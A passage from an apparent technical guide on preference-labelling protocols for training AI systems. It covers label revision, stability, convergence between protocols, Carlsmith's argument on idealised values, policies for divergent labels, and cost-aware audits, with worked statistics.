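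Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data rule by rule. People favoured the sensible version of a rule significantly more than its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's principle. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

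They then tested the second of these on 451 new participants online:

| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Original laboratory study | New online study |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the rule | 83% | 78% |
| Accepted its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of conflicts resolved by changing choices to fit the rule | 71% | 21% |
| The same, for the opposite rule | 17% | 7% |

The effect remained but was much smaller. If the last row measures only compliance, about a third of the online revisions in favour of the sensible rule may also have been compliance. Half of the online participants also accepted a rule that makes little sense, which suggests that many were not reading closely. Paid labellers who work online may behave more like these participants than like students in a laboratory.

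A labelling team can build a similar control from false conflicts. The team picks two outputs that look alike but deserve different labels, such as the same ibuprofen answer given to someone who takes apixaban and to someone who takes no other medicine. It then tells labellers that the correct, different labels may be inconsistent. Labellers who change the labels to match have either given in to pressure or missed the difference, so the team can't rely on their other revisions.

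Even willing labellers tire of reconsidering their answers. Laboratory participants left 31% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, though the difference could be due to chance. In another version, people who preferred to choose for themselves had to pay $1, so more of them accepted the rules and then faced more conflicts. The share they left in place rose from 33% to 65%.

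### Better answers or only tidier ones

Removing conflicts doesn't necessarily make labels more accurate. Suppose a labeller judges two equivalent items, and is right on each with a probability of 80%. The labels conflict 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If the labeller resolves each conflict with probability r of choosing the right label, then:

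accuracy after revision = 0.64 + 0.32 × r

| How the labeller resolves conflicts | Conflicts left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 32% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin (r = 0.5) | None | 80% |
| Usually picks the right label (r = 0.75) | None | 88% |
| Usually picks the wrong label (r = 0.25) | None | 72% |

All three kinds of revision produce perfectly consistent labels, regardless of their effect on accuracy. The labeller reviews only the pairs on which the two labels disagree, and so never reviews the 4% of pairs on which both are wrong.

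Gambles have no answer key, but Benjamin and colleagues could check whether students ended up with the same choices in both sessions. If students had merely been removing inconsistencies, they might have settled on one consistent set of choices in the first session and a different one in the second. Agreement between the sessions was 68.1% for the initial choices and 72.2% for the final ones. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the fall in conflicts, which was almost two-thirds.

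To interpret these figures, suppose that each choice matches a student's steady preference with probability p, independently in each session. With two options, the sessions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68.1% implies that p is about 80%, and 72.2% implies about 83%. Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, so some of the disagreement between sessions may have been reasonable. Among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, which implies that p rose from about 84% to 87%. On this reading, reconsidering improved the answers by only three or four percentage points.

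Revision can change how labellers answer on average even if their standards stay the same. Students moved towards riskier investments on average when they revised their choices, but Benjamin and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that the average attitude to risk had stayed about the same, while the variance of random errors had fallen by about 70%. The same could happen with labels. If a labeller's steady view is that 80% of outputs are acceptable, but they give the opposite label by mistake 20% of the time, they will accept 68% of outputs. Halving the mistakes raises that to 74%. A team that sees approval rise after revision should therefore check some of the changed items before it concludes that the labellers have become more lenient.

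### When giving reasons does harm

Asking labellers to explain their answers as they reconsider may make their judgements worse. In a study published in 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

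Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. A student might find it easier to write about a jam's lumps than its flavour. Expert rankings are a debatable standard for taste, since a student may like a jam that experts don't. The concern is still relevant to labels for prose or tone, where a labeller may find it easier to write "it used a bulleted list" than to explain why a reply felt cold.

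Later results suggest that the harm depends on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at a task suited to intuition and better at one suited to analysis. Benjamin and colleagues similarly report, in a review of earlier research, that explaining one's reasoning often helps with classroom mathematics but can hurt judgements that depend on feelings or on things that are hard to put into words. They also cover two papers on choices between gambles. Writing down reasons eliminated a framing effect in one and reduced it in the other.

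A team could therefore require reasons and evidence for labels about facts, code or calculations. For labels about style, it could let people choose first and make any explanation optional. It should also ask for the same amount of work whatever the labeller decides. The protocol in the loan example doesn't do this. Labellers have to describe a difference only if they keep different labels, so a tired labeller would soon learn that it's quicker to make them match.

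### Whether judgements last

A revised label is more useful if the labeller would still give it next week. In the retirement experiment, the median student went from six conflicts to two during the first session. Students began the second session with more conflicts than they had at the end of the first, but fewer than at its start, and the median fell to one by the end of the second. The same was true of students who saw new sums of money, so they were probably not just remembering their old answers. They seem to have learned to be more careful, and part of that care wore off within a few weeks.

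Moral judgements can also change without any attempt to revise them. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants changed their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time on average, and did so more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had people rate the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and the ratings also shifted between sessions.

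These changes make it harder to decide when reflection is finished. A team might plan to stop once a new round changes fewer than 2% of labels. That can work if labellers see their earlier answers, since Benjamin and colleagues' students changed only 1.9% of the consistent pairs they reviewed. But if labellers judge hard moral cases afresh in each round, more than 2% may change every time, and the team would never stop. The team should then check whether the changes in each direction roughly cancel out. If 60 labels out of 1,000 change from "accept" to "reject" and 58 change the other way, another round is unlikely to alter the overall result.

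### A stopping rule

For a protocol that shows labellers their earlier answers, a workable rule could be:

1. Show each labeller their conflicts, mixed with a few consistent pairs and a few false conflicts.
2. In the next round, show only the conflicts that remain and any that the revisions have created.
3. Stop when a round changes fewer than 2% of all labels, or after three rounds, because of fatigue.
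4. Mark an item as unsettled if its label changes and then changes back.
5. After two weeks, ask again about a random sample of the revised items, without showing the earlier labels.

Suppose a project has 1,000 labels and the software finds 120 conflicts. If labellers resolve 46% of the conflicts, changing one label per conflict, the first round changes 55 labels, or 5.5%. If they then resolve a fifth of the remaining 65 conflicts in the same way, the second round changes 13 labels, or 1.3%, and the process stops. At one minute per original label and two minutes per conflict, the first round adds 4 hours to about 17 hours of work, and the second adds about 2 more.

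The 2% threshold and the three-round limit are judgement calls, and the experiments on gambles can't determine the best values for labels. A supervisor might set a lower threshold for medical advice than for writing style. For each of the 52 conflicts that remain in this example, the team can accept both labels if the labeller has named a relevant difference. Otherwise, the team can send the pair to the supervisor or keep both labels as a sign of uncertainty.

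The delayed check in the last step shows whether asking labellers to reconsider was worthwhile. For each sampled item, the team compares the later answer with both the original and revised labels. If the later answers match the revised labels no more often than the original ones, the revisions have probably made the data more consistent but no closer to what the labellers steadily believe.

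## Whether different protocols give the same labels

Two labellers who use different protocols may each give the same considered answer every week, yet consistently disagree with each other. If reasonable protocols lead to the same labels, a supervisor can choose the cheapest. If they don't, the choice of protocol partly determines what the AI system learns to value.

Earlier sections described differences between quick and slow labels, between votes and discussions, and between wordings of the same question. But two sets of labels can also differ just because people are inconsistent, so a test of whether protocols converge has to separate differences caused by the protocols from noise.

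### How to test for convergence

The test needs one sample of items and two or more protocols:

1. Label every item under every protocol.
2. Run each protocol a second time, with new labellers from the same pool.
3. Calculate each protocol's retest agreement, from its own two runs.
4. Calculate cross-protocol agreement, from runs of different protocols.

If the two kinds of agreement are about equal, switching protocols changes the labels no more than repeating one of them does.

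Suppose two protocols give yes/no labels on whether an answer is acceptable. Each has 80% retest agreement, and they agree with each other on 68% of items. Assume each protocol has a stable label for every item, the one it would give most often over many runs, and that single runs depart from it independently.

When both protocols have the same stable label for an item, they agree as often as two runs of one protocol, 80% of the time. When their stable labels differ, they agree only if exactly one of the runs is wrong about its own stable label, which happens 20% of the time. If d is the share of items whose stable labels differ:

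cross-protocol agreement = 0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × d = 0.8 − 0.6d

Setting this to 0.68 gives d = 0.2, so the protocols have different stable labels for 20% of items. Out of 1,000 items, 800 have the same stable label under both protocols, and the protocols agree on 640 of those. They also agree by chance on 40 of the other 200, for a total of 680.

The protocols disagree on 32% of items, which overstates how often their stable labels differ, because two runs of a single protocol would disagree on 20%. Subtracting that 20% leaves 12 points, which is too low an estimate because noise sometimes makes the protocols agree when their stable labels differ.

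If the protocols have different retest agreement, R₁ and R₂, and their cross-protocol agreement is C, the formula becomes:

d = ½ × [1 − (2C − 1) / √((2R₁ − 1)(2R₂ − 1))]

If retest agreement is 90% for one protocol and 70% for the other, and cross-protocol agreement is still 68%, d is about 18%. The formula works only if both protocols have retest agreement above 50%.

The estimate of 20% depends on several assumptions, and it can change a lot when one of them fails:

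| Assumption | Example of a failure | Share of items that really differ |
|---|---|---|
| Every item is equally noisy | Half the items have 90% retest agreement and half have 70% | Between 15% and 30%, depending on which items differ |
| Two runs of one protocol err independently | Labellers remember old answers, which raises retest agreement from 74% to 80% | 12.5% |
| Different protocols err independently | Both protocols use the same people, which raises cross-protocol agreement from 62% to 68% | 30% |
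| Mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections are equally likely | Tired labellers approve too much | The formula needs a separate error rate for each label |

Using new labellers for every run helps with the second and third assumptions. Even when all the assumptions hold, chance leaves a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points with 1,000 items and about 11 with 100.

The team can then look for the items on which the protocols really differ. The best candidates are those labelled yes in both runs of one protocol and no in both runs of the other. In the example, about 140 of the 1,000 items would fit this pattern, and about 124 of those would have different stable labels. If nearly all the no labels on these items come from one protocol, it may just be stricter, and the supervisor can decide how strict the labels should be. If about half come from each, the labels probably depend on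 different considerations under the two protocols.

### Ratings and rankings of the same outputs

A team can ask labellers to score each output or to choose the better of two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared these formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In the rating format, labellers scored each answer from 1 to 7. In the ranking format, they saw two answers and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. They did this for 500 comparisons by people and about 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model.

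| Result of the two formats | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The human figures correspond to a kappa of only about 0.11, but most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, people's verdicts matched about two-thirds of the time.

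The study reports no retest on the same scale, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Within the ranking format, the researchers compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and rankings is about 63%, so changing the format seems to have mattered little more than changing the person. The comparison is rough because combined verdicts from several people are steadier than one person's, but it is a reason not to attribute all of the 60% disagreement to the format.

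The labellers' explanations don't reveal a simple pattern either. In one example, people rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate answer in a direct comparison. In another, the rankers liked an answer because it was dense, while the raters penalised it for being dense. Pairs with inconsistent verdicts were closer in quality, as one would expect if noise caused many of the mismatches.

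Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affected trained models. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked its favourite. People compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, again using both formats:

| How Alpaca's answer was chosen | Gain in win rate, judged by human rankings | Gain in win rate, judged by human ratings |
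|---|---|---|
| By the reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| By the reward model trained on rankings | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer, which won 33.9% of the time when people ranked. Training on rankings appeared twice as useful as training on ratings when the evaluation used rankings, but that advantage disappeared when the evaluation used ratings. The 0.7-point difference in the last column is too small to show that ratings were better, since a win rate from 553 comparisons has a margin of error of about 4 points. The results more clearly show that a team can't validate its labelling format by testing the trained model in that format alone.

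These were small models by current standards, but newer AI labellers can also be sensitive to format. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) gave a model the same comparisons twice, changing only whether it answered with a structured record or a single digit. The two labels matched on 47.2% of 500 items. The change moved 146 items from A to B and three the other way. Random noise would rarely be so one-sided, so the model's stable labels almost certainly differed between the two formats.

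### Experts and crowdworkers

Most of Jha's study concerns who does the labelling. In MultiPref, the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. Jha looked at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

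Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items are probably easier than average. But the experts disagreed with one another on 50.1% of all items, and that much noise can make even unanimous pairs give different labels. Suppose that every item has one stable label (A, B or tie), the same for experts and crowdworkers. Each person gives that label two-thirds of the time and each of the other two labels one-sixth of the time. Two people then agree half the time, about as often as the experts did. A unanimous pair of experts and a unanimous pair of crowdworkers would still give different labels on about 20% of items. When the stable label is A or B, they would pick opposite winners about 10% of the time.

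These figures are close to what Jha observed, so noise could explain much of the apparent difference between the groups. It would explain less if some items were much easier than others, because unanimous pairs would then come mostly from the easy items. Two experts per item are too few to show how much of the difference is noise. With four experts per item, a team could check how often two pairs disagree when each pair is unanimous.

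Labels from two protocols can differ on individual items but still average out to the same ranking of models. In MultiPref, experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. Jha estimates that these differences between the two groups' labels would change at least one position 86% of the time in a ranking of ten models, and almost always in a ranking of twenty. Reward models learn from individual labels, so matching rankings are weak evidence that training on either protocol's labels would produce the same system. Jha did not train reward models to check this.

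The choice of human labellers also affects how reliable an AI labeller appears. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first suspected noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation when the most consistent judge showed the smallest difference, and the cause remains unknown.

Other comparisons suggest the result depends on the task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers followed the same written instructions as the study's human coders but agreed with those coders less than AI models did. The crowdworkers disagreed with one another most on ambiguous texts.

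*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports much closer agreement. An expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, using the crowdworkers' two-question screen without seeing their labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of comments, with a kappa of 0.73. An AI model matched the expert on 75.8%, and in 26 of the 29 mismatches it marked a comment as hostile when the expert did not. The expert's notes suggest this was because the model sometimes assumed that an unclear comment referred to immigrants. A team could correct for that by changing the model's instructions, which wouldn't work for random errors.

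### Agreement from a shared source

Protocols, like the members of a panel, can make the same error, and comparing their labels then won't reveal it. If two teams of pharmacists rely on the same drug reference and it omits an interaction, they may all approve the same dangerous answer, and the formula would give zero as the share of items labelled differently.

AI assistance can create this kind of agreement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to choose the themes that applied to 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or as labels already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

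| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of the correct labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct. In the last row, which used text suggestions, GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose only because its suggestions had influenced the people who provided the correct labels.

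The suggestions also changed the study's findings. People working alone marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive in four quotations, while people who saw text suggestions marked it in 19. The task had no independent answer key, so the result doesn't show which number was more accurate. It still shows that an assisted protocol can look more reliable than an unassisted one because everyone received the same advice. Two assisted protocols that use the same AI model could agree closely for this reason, even if they differ in time, wording and labellers.

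High retest agreement has the same weakness. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), AI labels for distorted patterns of thinking were more consistent than the original human labels. Three experts then reviewed 101 examples on which the two sets differed. Their preferences split almost evenly between the AI and human labels, so the more consistent labels were not noticeably more convincing. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases.

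As with panels, agreement is stronger evidence when the labellers have different training. A team can also use separate references, AI assistants from different developers and some items with verified answers. But some biases may affect every available protocol. If all labellers trust fluent answers more, changing the reference book won't reveal that bias, and questions of value have no verified answers to check the labels against.

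### An experiment that varies three settings together

None of the studies reported here varies time, information and discussion together. Their results therefore can't show whether discussion still matters once people have good references, or whether references are useful only to people with enough time to read them. An experiment with two levels of each setting would give eight protocols:

| Setting | Lower level | Higher level |
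|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Information | The item only | References and search |
| Discussion | Two people label separately | Two people exchange reasons, then label separately |

Every protocol should use two people, so that the protocols with discussion don't also have an extra opinion. A coin toss can settle any disagreement that remains. Discussion should count toward the time limit, because otherwise the pairs that talk would also get more time.

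The team would assign pairs of labellers to protocols at random and run every protocol twice on the same 300 items. No one should see an item more than once. The work would take up to 1,760 hours, or about 11 hours each for 160 people. The items should include both factual questions with verified answers and questions of taste and value. The team should analyse each type separately.

Eight protocols make 28 pairs, and the formula can estimate how many stable labels differ within each pair. The most informative comparison is between quick protocols and careful ones. If the careful protocols agree with one another much more than the quick ones do, even after correcting for noise, the extra effort is bringing the labels closer together. If extra effort makes each protocol more consistent with itself but the protocols still differ from one another, it may only be making labellers more settled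 in different answers.

Fixing the order of the steps could also affect the labels. People who talk before they look anything up may then search for evidence that supports their partner's view, while people who search first bring what they found to the conversation. Two of the eight protocols combine discussion with references, one for each time limit, so testing both orders would add two more protocols.

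### Carlsmith's argument against a single ideal

Even a perfect experiment might find that careful protocols give different labels. This would show that at least one of them is flawed only if the supervisor has a single reflective judgement, an assumption that Carlsmith (2021) questions in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value, for example after learning all the relevant facts.

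Idealisation works well for factual mistakes. Someone who wants gin but is about to drink petrol would choose differently if they knew what was in the glass, because they would still want gin. But people also have conflicting desires and principles, and facts alone don't determine how to balance them. Two idealisation procedures could start with the same person and the same facts, then resolve those conflicts differently.

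Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could regard reading it as brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight afterwards. The values that the ideal procedure produces therefore depend on whether it includes the novel. The order of reading could matter too, if the first book someone reads affects how they interpret every later one.

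He considers three ways to identify the correct procedure:

- **By an independent standard.** Full information is the most promising candidate, but it doesn't determine how to weigh competing values. Adding requirements such as empathy or calmness already involves a value judgement.
- **By the person's present attitudes.** People may have no settled view about how they ought to reflect. If their present view settles the matter anyway, it becomes impossible for them to be mistaken about it.
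- **By the idealised person's attitudes.** This is circular, since it takes a procedure to produce the idealised person. A procedure can also pass the test too easily, because someone it has brainwashed may approve of it.

Extending the process doesn't obviously solve the problem. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody checked their reasoning for another thousand years. Carlsmith concludes that people can use their possible idealised selves as advisers but must still choose which of them to trust.

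A labelling protocol idealises the labeller's judgement only slightly, but the supervisor still has to decide whether a labeller should study the arguments for one side first, consult a colleague or imagine the consequences vividly. If Carlsmith is right, two protocols may give the same item different labels without either being wrong.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that reasonable procedures will converge on most practical cases. In the ibuprofen example, people with very different values can agree that an answer shouldn't cause dangerous bleeding, and they would judge the answer differently only if someone didn't know about the interaction. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how good the long-term future might be, notes that many apparent moral disagreements are really about facts. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia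 only because they expect different social consequences, so better information could bring them closer to agreement.

Forethought nevertheless gives reasons to doubt that people would still agree after much longer reflection. People agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. As technology makes it easier to pursue particular goals, the people who hold them may want very different things. The essay compares reflection to people walking in different directions from the same place, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

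The comparison gives some reason to expect labellers to agree on ordinary items, because they reflect for minutes or hours. It gives much less reason to expect agreement on unfamiliar questions, such as which kinds of digital minds people should create. A team can partly check the optimistic reply by running the convergence test separately for medical facts, everyday advice and disputed moral questions. However, agreement after an hour wouldn't show what people would think after a year.

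Another reply, from a commenter on *On the limits of idealized values*, is to improve one's judgement in small steps, endorsing each step before taking it, instead of searching for a final ideal. A supervisor might first make sure labellers have enough sleep and correct information, then let them propose the next improvement. This seems sensible while there are obvious faults to fix. But the commenter concedes that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements, and that early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

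The remaining reply is to accept a range of answers. Most useful concepts have vague boundaries, but we can still recognise clear cases. Carlsmith himself thinks his plausible idealised selves would almost all reject some aims, such as torturing cats, even if they differed about much else. Similarly, reasonable protocols might differ on whether a message offering a loan should suggest a signed note, but agree that it shouldn't threaten the borrower.

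This reply fits many labelling tasks well, because a reward model can give similar scores to several permissible answers. But the supervisor still has to decide which protocols are reasonable enough to define the range. Adding a very strict protocol, for example, could make every blunt answer impermissible. The argument that there is no privileged idealisation therefore still applies to answers whose permissibility depends on the choice of protocols, although it no longer affects every item.

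### What to do when labels diverge

Before choosing a policy for handling different labels, a team should check whether one protocol missed a fact. If some people consulted a drug reference and others didn't, a vote between them would count the judgements of people who lacked the relevant information. The supervisor has three main options for the differences that remain. The comparison below is based on reasoning about how they would work, not on experiments.

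| Policy | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one protocol by authority | Gives a clear target and someone accountable for it | Hides the fact that other reasonable protocols disagreed |
| Keep the spread as uncertainty | Preserves information about disputed items | Leaves open how the system should act on them |
| Reward only what every protocol approves | Protects against a mistake by a single lenient protocol | Makes the system too cautious or evasive |

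The choice of protocol can greatly affect a trained model. Suppose a direct answer gets 90% of the labels under one protocol and 30% under another. Using the earlier Bradley–Terry calculation, with β = 0.5 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, training on the first protocol's labels produces the direct answer about 99% of the time, compared with about 16% for the second. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both gives 69%, which neither protocol would produce alone.

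**Authority** suits a supervisor who has the right to decide, such as a company choosing the tone of its own product. The supervisor should choose the protocol before seeing its labels for disputed items. Otherwise they may pick whichever protocol confirms their first impression. But Carlsmith points out that people can reasonably distrust a procedure because of the conclusions it produces. A supervisor could therefore keep the right to change the protocol, provided they record the reason and apply the new protocol to every item, including those whose labels they liked.

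**Keeping the spread** means storing the label from each protocol instead of one combined label. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats experts' disagreements as something to study, and cites earlier evidence that majority votes can erase important differences between labellers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping an AI labeller's probability for each category preserved information about human judgements that was lost when only the most likely category was kept. The study used these probabilities for statistical analysis, not to train reward models, so it supports keeping the information but not any particular way of using it in training.

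One possible way is to reduce the reward when protocols disagree:

reward = average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three protocols score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all score another answer 0.65. The first answer has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65. With λ = 0.5, its reward falls to about 0.56, so training favours the second. Setting λ to zero ignores the disagreement, while a high λ comes close to requiring unanimous approval. The formula makes the supervisor's choice explicit but can't determine the right value of λ. Each score should be an average over several runs of the protocol, since otherwise the formula would penalise ordinary noise as if it were a difference in values.

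**Unanimity** is attractive when a wrong approval could cause serious harm, but noise makes it reject some answers that every protocol would normally approve. Under the assumptions used earlier, a protocol with 80% retest agreement gives its stable label about 89% of the time. If three such protocols are each run once on an answer they would all normally approve, at least one rejects it about 30% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs within each protocol reduces this to about 10%, but requires nine labels per answer instead of three.

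Requiring every protocol to approve an answer also favours answers that avoid contentious points. For a message about a family loan, one protocol might reward recommending a signed note and another might penalise it as preachy, while both approve a reply that avoids the subject of repayment. The system would then learn to leave out advice that users need. A team can detect this by including direct and evasive answers to the same request in its test items. It can also treat disagreement between protocols as missing information instead of a rejection, so that training neither rewards nor penalises the disputed answer.

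Forethought thinks a very good future is more likely to come about through compromise between different moral views than through complete agreement. In labelling, a compromise could use each protocol for the questions where its strengths matter most. For example, the pharmacists' protocol might supply the labels for whether medical advice is safe, and a panel of users the labels for whether its tone is acceptable. Someone still has to divide up the questions, and a few will belong to more than one protocol. A warning that frightens patients into stopping a necessary drug is a matter of both tone and safety.

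## Applying a few careful labels to a whole training run

Whichever protocol a supervisor chooses, its careful version is usually too expensive to use on every item. Suppose a project needs 100,000 labels:

| | One minute each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1,667 hours | 100,000 hours |
| People needed to finish in a year | 1 | About 56 |
| Cost at $30 an hour | $50,000 | $3 million |
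| Cost at $100 an hour, for professionals | $167,000 | $10 million |

With $200,000 and labellers at $30 an hour, the team could buy a quick label for every item and a one-hour label for 5,000 of them. It then has to choose those 5,000 items and work out how to use their one-hour labels to improve the labels on the other 95%. Predicting slow labels directly from quick ones worked only modestly in the 2018 study, so teams need other methods.

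### Choosing the items

A careful label is most useful when it is likely to change the quick label and the change matters:

value of a careful label = chance that it changes the quick label × harm from leaving the label wrong

Suppose a careful label has a 40% chance of reversing the quick label on a choice between two poems, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm. For a medical answer, the chance is 3%, but a mistake does 100 units of harm. Multiplying the chance by the harm gives 0.4 for the poems and 3 for the medical answer, so the team should check the medical answer first, even though its quick label is much more likely to be right.

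The supervisor has to judge the harm. To estimate the chance of a change, a team can use several signals, but each has a blind spot:

| Signal | Items it selects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Those on which quick labels differ | Errors that fool everyone |
| Model uncertainty | Those whose two answers get similar scores from the reward model | Errors the reward model has learned confidently |
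| Response time | Those that labellers took unusually long to judge | Errors that people make quickly |

In the ibuprofen example, lay labellers might quickly and unanimously choose the dangerous answer, and a reward model trained on their labels would predict that choice with high confidence. None of the three signals would select this item, but a rule that sends every question about medicines to a pharmacist would.

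Another option is to look for items that resemble the reward model's known mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this method to build a set of reward models at the company Skywork AI. They tested their current reward model on comparisons that people had carefully verified, then searched a large unverified pool for similar comparisons. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the verified choice, the number of similar items to fetch was:

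- 8, if p was 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher

The method therefore added eight new items for each verified item that the model got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 95% confidence. AI labellers then judged the new items, using similar human-labelled comparisons as examples. It used each careful label both to find a weakness and to show the AI labellers how to judge such cases. Unlike the signals in the table, this method can find confident mistakes, but only of a kind that somebody has already verified.

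### What response time measures

Response time is an attractive signal because the labelling software can record it for free. The usual theory behind it is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in the 1970s. In this model, a person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. Let v be the drift, the average evidence per second in favour of the answer that looks better to this person, and let a be the threshold. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second:

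chance of choosing the answer that looks better = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. A strong preference means a high drift, so the choice is both faster and more predictable:

| Labeller and pair | Threshold | Drift | Average time | Chance of choosing the answer that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
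| Typical labeller, close pair | 5 | 0.1 | 23 seconds | 73% |
| Typical labeller, clear pair | 5 | 0.4 | 12 seconds | 98% |
| Cautious labeller, clear pair | 10 | 0.4 | 25 seconds | Over 99.9% |

The formula for the choice has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with 2av as the difference between the scores. We therefore need both choices and response times to distinguish a strong preference from a cautious labeller.

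A cautious labeller can take longer over a clear pair than a typical labeller takes over a close one, so *ResponseRank* compares response times only within each labeller. The method ranks each labeller's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% of the data.

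The result with real labellers was much weaker. The researchers used MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures whether such models recognise the best answer. Response time performed poorly, and they concluded it was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. Using labellers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four labellers raised it by 3.0 points.

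The researchers suspect that MultiPref's procedure obscured the signal, because labellers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. A simpler task might give better results. Measuring agreement also takes more labelling than recording response time, since each comparison needs several labels.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), offers a theoretical argument for using response times. They study a model that must infer a new person's preferences from examples of their choices. They prove that the model can remain wrong even with unlimited examples, and report that adding response times solves the problem. However, the proof concerns a simplified, single-layer model. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover the person's preferences from enough choices, so the proof doesn't show that the choices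 lack the necessary information.

Even a perfect measure of preference strength would miss some items that need careful labels, because preference strength depends on how the answers look to the labeller. If a dangerous answer looks much better than a safe one, the labeller will choose it quickly and confidently, and a team that reserves careful labels for slow choices will skip that comparison.

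### Random audits

A team has to check some items at random to find errors that no signal predicts. Karnofsky suggests taking AI-written code that has passed the normal checks and re-examining it with 100 times the usual effort. This could mean using the best human examiners, giving AI examiners far more computing power, or breaking the code into small pieces. An auditor could also use newer AI assistance to recheck examples from early in training. If each audit takes 100 times as long as a normal label, auditing 1% of items doubles the total working time.

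An audit sample can also correct a statistic calculated from quick labels. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this called prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements:

corrected rate = quick rate on all items + (slow rate in the audit − quick rate in the audit)

Suppose the approval rate across all 100,000 items is 62% with quick labels. In a random audit of 1,000 of those items, the rate is 60% with quick labels and 52% with slow labels. The quick-label rate was 8 percentage points too high in the audit, so the corrected rate for all the items is 62 − 8 = 54%.

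The quick labels show that the audit sample happened to have a slightly lower approval rate than the full set. Correcting the slow labels' 52% for this difference gives a more precise estimate than reporting it unchanged, if quick and slow labels usually agree. Suppose they differ on 14% of audited items, with 11% approved in the quick labels but rejected in the slow ones, and 3% the reverse. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for the slow labels alone. Reaching the same precision without quick labels would take about 1,800 slow labels instead of 1,000.

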